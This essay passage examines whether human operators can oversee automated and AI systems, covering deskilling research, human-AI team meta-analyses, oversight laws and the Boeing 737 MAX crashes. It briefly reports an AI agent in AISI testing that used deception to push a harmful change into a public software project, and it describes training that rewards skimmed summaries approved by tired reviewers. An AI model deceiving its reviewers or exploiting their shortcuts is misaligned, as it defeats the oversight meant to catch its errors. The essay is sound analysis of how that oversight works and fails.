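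A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they had AI and 27.2% after they stopped using it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Less experienced doctors found such growths more often while they had the software, but showed no significant lasting gain or loss.

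Both results may be right. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. The Norwegian trial also doesn't rule out a moderate loss, since its statistical range for experienced doctors includes a fall of about five percentage points.

The Polish situation is more relevant to human control of AI, because an operator normally takes over from a system that was working until recently, without months of unaided practice in between. If skills return after a period without AI, regular unaided work should help preserve them.

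Doctors may lose unaided skill without the AI harming patients overall. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without, about 1.2 times as many. The same increase would raise the Polish doctors' original rate to roughly 34% with AI. Even if their unaided rate fell to 22.4%, they would find more adenomas in total than before as long as AI was available in more than half of their examinations, though they would be a weaker backup when it failed.

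### Does supervision wear down the supervisor?

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user gets less practice at looking for evidence and working through problems. The agent also produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can review them, so the user turns to shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan or that code is correct because it passes its tests.

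They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train models on people's approvals. If a tired reviewer approves a confident, easily skimmed summary without looking further, the developer counts this as a success. Training then makes such summaries more common, even if nobody intends it, and the next reviewer becomes less likely to look closely.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise as they happen. They also argue against relying on better explanations to solve the problem, since users rarely study explanations in depth and a wrong one can mislead.

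Their account is plausible, but much of the evidence is self-reported or concerns other uses of AI, such as writing essays. The Norwegian trial is also a reason not to assume the damage is permanent. The claim that supervision fails when people do nothing but supervise is better supported than the claim that using agents makes people worse at thinking in general.

### Whether people improve the outcome

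An operator who notices a problem and acts may still make things worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed each difference in performance as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results.

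People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64). But they did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). The result depended heavily on which that was:

| Better when working alone | The combination compared with the better one |
|---|---|
| People | Better (g = 0.46) |
| AI | Worse (g = −0.54) |

Two tasks from one set of experiments illustrate the difference. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people with the AI's help 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81%, and people with the AI's help 90%.

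In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Out of 100 hotel reviews, the AI alone got 27 wrong, and the person and AI together got 31 wrong. People must therefore have introduced four more errors than they corrected. In the bird task, they corrected 17 more errors than they introduced for every 100 answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

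Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents collect 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, such as language models. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 results allow the second comparison. The researchers checked a sample of just 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, so the data may contain errors. These are unlikely to explain the main finding, because it agrees with the earlier analysis.

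Many favourable studies make the easier comparison, between people with AI help and people alone. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), for instance, help from a small Llama model raised people's scores by 16 percentage points on average, and help from GPT-4o raised them by 24. These results are good evidence for giving people AI, but the argument for a human operator needs a comparison between a person working with AI and the AI alone. As AI improves, it will outperform people at more tasks, and in tasks where AI is better, giving a person the final say has tended to lower the score.

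However, a human reviewer can make a system safer even while lowering its average accuracy. Suppose a bookkeeper reviews 10,000 payments, delays 40 good ones at a cost of €50 each, and stops one fraud of €50,000. Although 40 of the 41 interventions were mistakes, the bookkeeper has saved the firm €48,000. An experiment that counts every error equally would record this as a failure. Participants in the hotel experiment also had little information besides the review and the AI's prediction, whereas a bookkeeper may know that a supplier went bankrupt last week.

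The experiments therefore count most against having a person re-decide every case from the same information as the AI, and much less against having a person bring separate knowledge to a few high-stakes cases. In the 2026 analysis, results were also better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but the experiments differed in too many other ways to show that dividing the task was the cause.

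### Rules that assume oversight works

Many laws nevertheless rely on a person to catch an algorithm's mistakes. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policy documents, including 23 proposed or enacted laws. One Washington State law allows agencies to use facial recognition for certain high-impact decisions only with "meaningful human review".

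Green finds two flaws in these policies. First, most research suggests that people cannot reliably do what the policies expect of them. Second, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable. An agency can then adopt a tool it would otherwise have had to reject, and when the tool makes a mistake, the agency and the seller can blame the employee who was supposed to catch it.

Green proposes institutional oversight rather than letting the algorithms decide alone. An agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. It could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved the justification.

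Defenders of human review can answer that it has purposes besides catching errors. A benefits claimant may need to explain circumstances that the form has no box for, and an employee with discretion can consider them. Green accepts the value of such discretion, but a rule that puts an employee at the end of the process does not ensure that the employee has time to listen. The experiments also suggest that review can help where people are better than the algorithm. This makes it reasonable to demand evidence for each use, as Green does, and harder to conclude that human oversight fails in general. Manheim and Homewood similarly accept that a human in the loop can provide effective control if the designers intend it and can give a substantive argument that it works.

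### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft certification can depend heavily on an assumption about people. The 737 MAX had a function called MCAS, which was conventional software, not AI. If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, MCAS pushed the nose down by adjusting the stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail. Pilots could counter this with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later. A separate pair of cutout switches disconnected the stabilizer's motor.

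In October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia and killed 189 people. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed and killed 157. On both flights, one sensor gave a false high reading and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

In September 2019, the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* described how Boeing assessed this hazard. Following official guidance, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise unwanted movements of the stabilizer, act immediately, and follow the right procedure from memory. It therefore classed the hazard as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The class determines how strict the safety requirements for equipment, procedures and training are, so the optimistic assumption about pilots reduced the protection they received.

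Boeing tested the assumption in a simulator, but it moved the stabilizer without simulating the broken sensor. On the real flights, the sensor's false reading also set off a device that shakes the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots had to find the right procedure amid these warnings. In terms of the six premises, Boeing had tested whether pilots understood a stabilizer movement on its own, but not whether they understood it when the fault that would cause it was also present.

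The last step could fail too. The Ethiopian crew discussed the cutout switches, and flight data indicate they used them. But the aircraft was still out of balance, so they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. The data suggest the switches were on again about half a minute before the crash, after which MCAS pushed the nose down again.

The NTSB stressed that its report did not analyse the pilots' actions. In seven recommendations to the US aviation regulator, it said that manufacturers should consider every alert that could accompany a fault, and that the regulator should develop methods for checking assumptions about pilots. It also said that aircraft should direct pilots to the most urgent action when several alerts go off at once.

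### When a person prevented harm

The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft and landed safely. After several unwanted stabilizer movements, the captain used the cutout switches to turn off the stabilizer motor. When the captain turned it back on, the problem returned almost at once, so the captain switched it off again and the crew adjusted the stabilizer by hand for the rest of the flight.

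This is strong evidence that a person can rescue a failing system when no rule in the software would have done so. But the NTSB found that the pilots' responses on all three flights, including the one that landed, differed from what Boeing had assumed.

In a more recent case, in July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing AI agents with internet access and some of their safeguards switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, one agent used deception to try to get a harmful change approved in a public software project. A human maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes the project accepts, refused it.

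The maintainer had three advantages that a driver with four seconds to respond does not have. The change could not take effect without approval, postponing the decision did no harm, and the maintainer could examine the change itself instead of relying on the agent's description.

In several cases, AISI judged that the margin between failure and success was narrow because it depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. AISI staff stopped the tests within an hour of an alert about unusual data transfers, but the behaviour had started three days earlier.

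Such cases are also hard to count. When a bookkeeper rejects a fraudulent invoice, nobody writes an accident report, so lists of disasters make operators look worse than they are. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticises specialists who treat variation in how people work only as a source of error, and calls this variation "an indispensable asset". The captain's improvised test of the switches is a good example of its value. But unnoticed failures also go uncounted, especially when they do no immediate damage.

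### Designs that help the operator

Several measures can strengthen particular steps. Most of those below come from Bainbridge or from Mitchell and colleagues:

| Measure | How it helps | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Drills and regular work without the AI | Keeps skills and knowledge in use | Nobody can rehearse an unknown fault |
| Independent information | Lets the operator check the system against a source it does not use | The second source costs money and takes time to read |
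| Deciding before seeing the AI's answer | Stops the answer from influencing the person | The person has to do the whole task |
| Breaks and rotation | Limits fatigue | The next person has to learn the current situation |
| Separate roles | The reviewer gains nothing from approving | The reviewer may know less about the task |

Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. Since nobody can simulate unknown faults, she wants training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She observes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely get practice. A company that bought such a system to save on labour may therefore have to spend some of the savings on training.

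She cites a proposal to provide independent information by wiring the most important readings directly to a display, so that they remain available when the computer fails. For the payment agent, the equivalent would be a list of verified account numbers that it cannot edit.

The measures have side effects. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that planting errors and timing each review are forms of workplace surveillance, and managers may use the results to judge performance. People may also dislike systems that make them think harder. Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several measures, and they point out that breaks, rotation and audits work even when operators do not realise that their judgement is getting worse.

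Some problems call for removing the person from the critical step. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap. Where a failure develops within seconds, she calls for a reliable automatic response. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, she says nobody should build the process.

### How much credit an operator deserves

Engineers in the chemical, oil and gas industries use a method called layer of protection analysis to estimate how often a dangerous event would start and how much each safeguard reduces the risk. They usually credit an operator who responds to an alarm with at most a tenfold reduction, which assumes that the response fails no more than one time in ten.

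Suppose the level control on a tank fails once in ten years, and the company wants the tank to overflow no more than once in 10,000 years. It needs to make overflows 1,000 times less frequent. The operator can reduce the frequency by a factor of ten, so other safeguards, such as an automatic shut-off valve, have to provide the remaining factor of 100.

Even the factor of ten normally applies only if the alarm does not depend on the equipment that has failed, and the operator has enough time and has practised a clear response. A second alarm that goes to the same person is usually given no further credit, because someone who misses the first may miss both.

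If a person prevents a share s of the harm, the risk falls by a factor of

1 / (1 − s).

Six steps that each succeed 90% of the time give s = 0.53, which reduces the risk by a factor of about 2. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, which reduced the risk by a factor of less than 1.2. In either case, a company would be far too optimistic if it assumed from a job description that its reviewers reduce the risk by a factor of ten.

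Giving the operator more credit in the safety argument requires testing the whole chain. TS 8200, the ISO/IEC specification on controllability, calls for testing the transfer of control. To test the safety argument, such a test has to start with a realistic fault, including all the confusing signals that come with it, and continue through to the outcome, because measuring only whether the operator presses the button would repeat Boeing's mistake.

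The number of tests matters too. To be 95% confident that a response fails no more than one time in ten, a company needs n successful drills without a single failure, where

n ≥ log(0.05) / log(0.9) ≈ 28.4.

That means 29 drills in a row. A hundredfold reduction would require 299, which is one reason to seek the remaining safety from other measures. Operators should not know when a drill is coming, and the result applies only to the kinds of fault the drills included. A firm that gives its payment agent a new model should repeat the drills, because the new model may make mistakes the bookkeeper has never seen.
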